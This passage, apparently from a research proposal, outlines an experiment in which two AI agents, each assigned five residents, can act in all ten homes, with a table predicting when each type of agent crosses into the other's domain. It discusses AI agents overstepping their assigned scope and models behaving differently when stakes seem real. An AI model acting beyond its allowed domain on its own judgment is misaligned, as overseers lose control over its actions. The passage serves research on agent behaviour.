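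Researchers could test this with models that already weigh safety and independence differently. They would first check that two models accepted the same facts about ten residents, then assign five residents to each model and give both the tools to act in all ten homes. They could then vary what each agent thinks intervening would do for the other agent's residents, which would help show why an agent stays out of the other's homes.

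| Reason for keeping out | Both think crossing would harm the resident | Both think it would help | Only the agent that could cross thinks it would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| To avoid harm | Stays out | Crosses | Crosses |
| To avoid overriding the other agent's judgment | Stays out | Crosses | Stays out |
| To respect the other agent's domain | Stays out | Stays out unless invited | Stays out |

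The crossings Kanchi measured most resemble the case in the first column of results, where all three kinds of agent behave alike. The dispute between A and B belongs in the last column. The middle column would show whether an agent that stays out of a dispute respects the boundary itself or only the other agent's opinion.

The researchers would also have to make crossing the boundary matter to the agents. A model that treats the residents as characters in a game may stay out only because its instructions say so, which would reveal little about what it would do if it believed someone's life was at stake.
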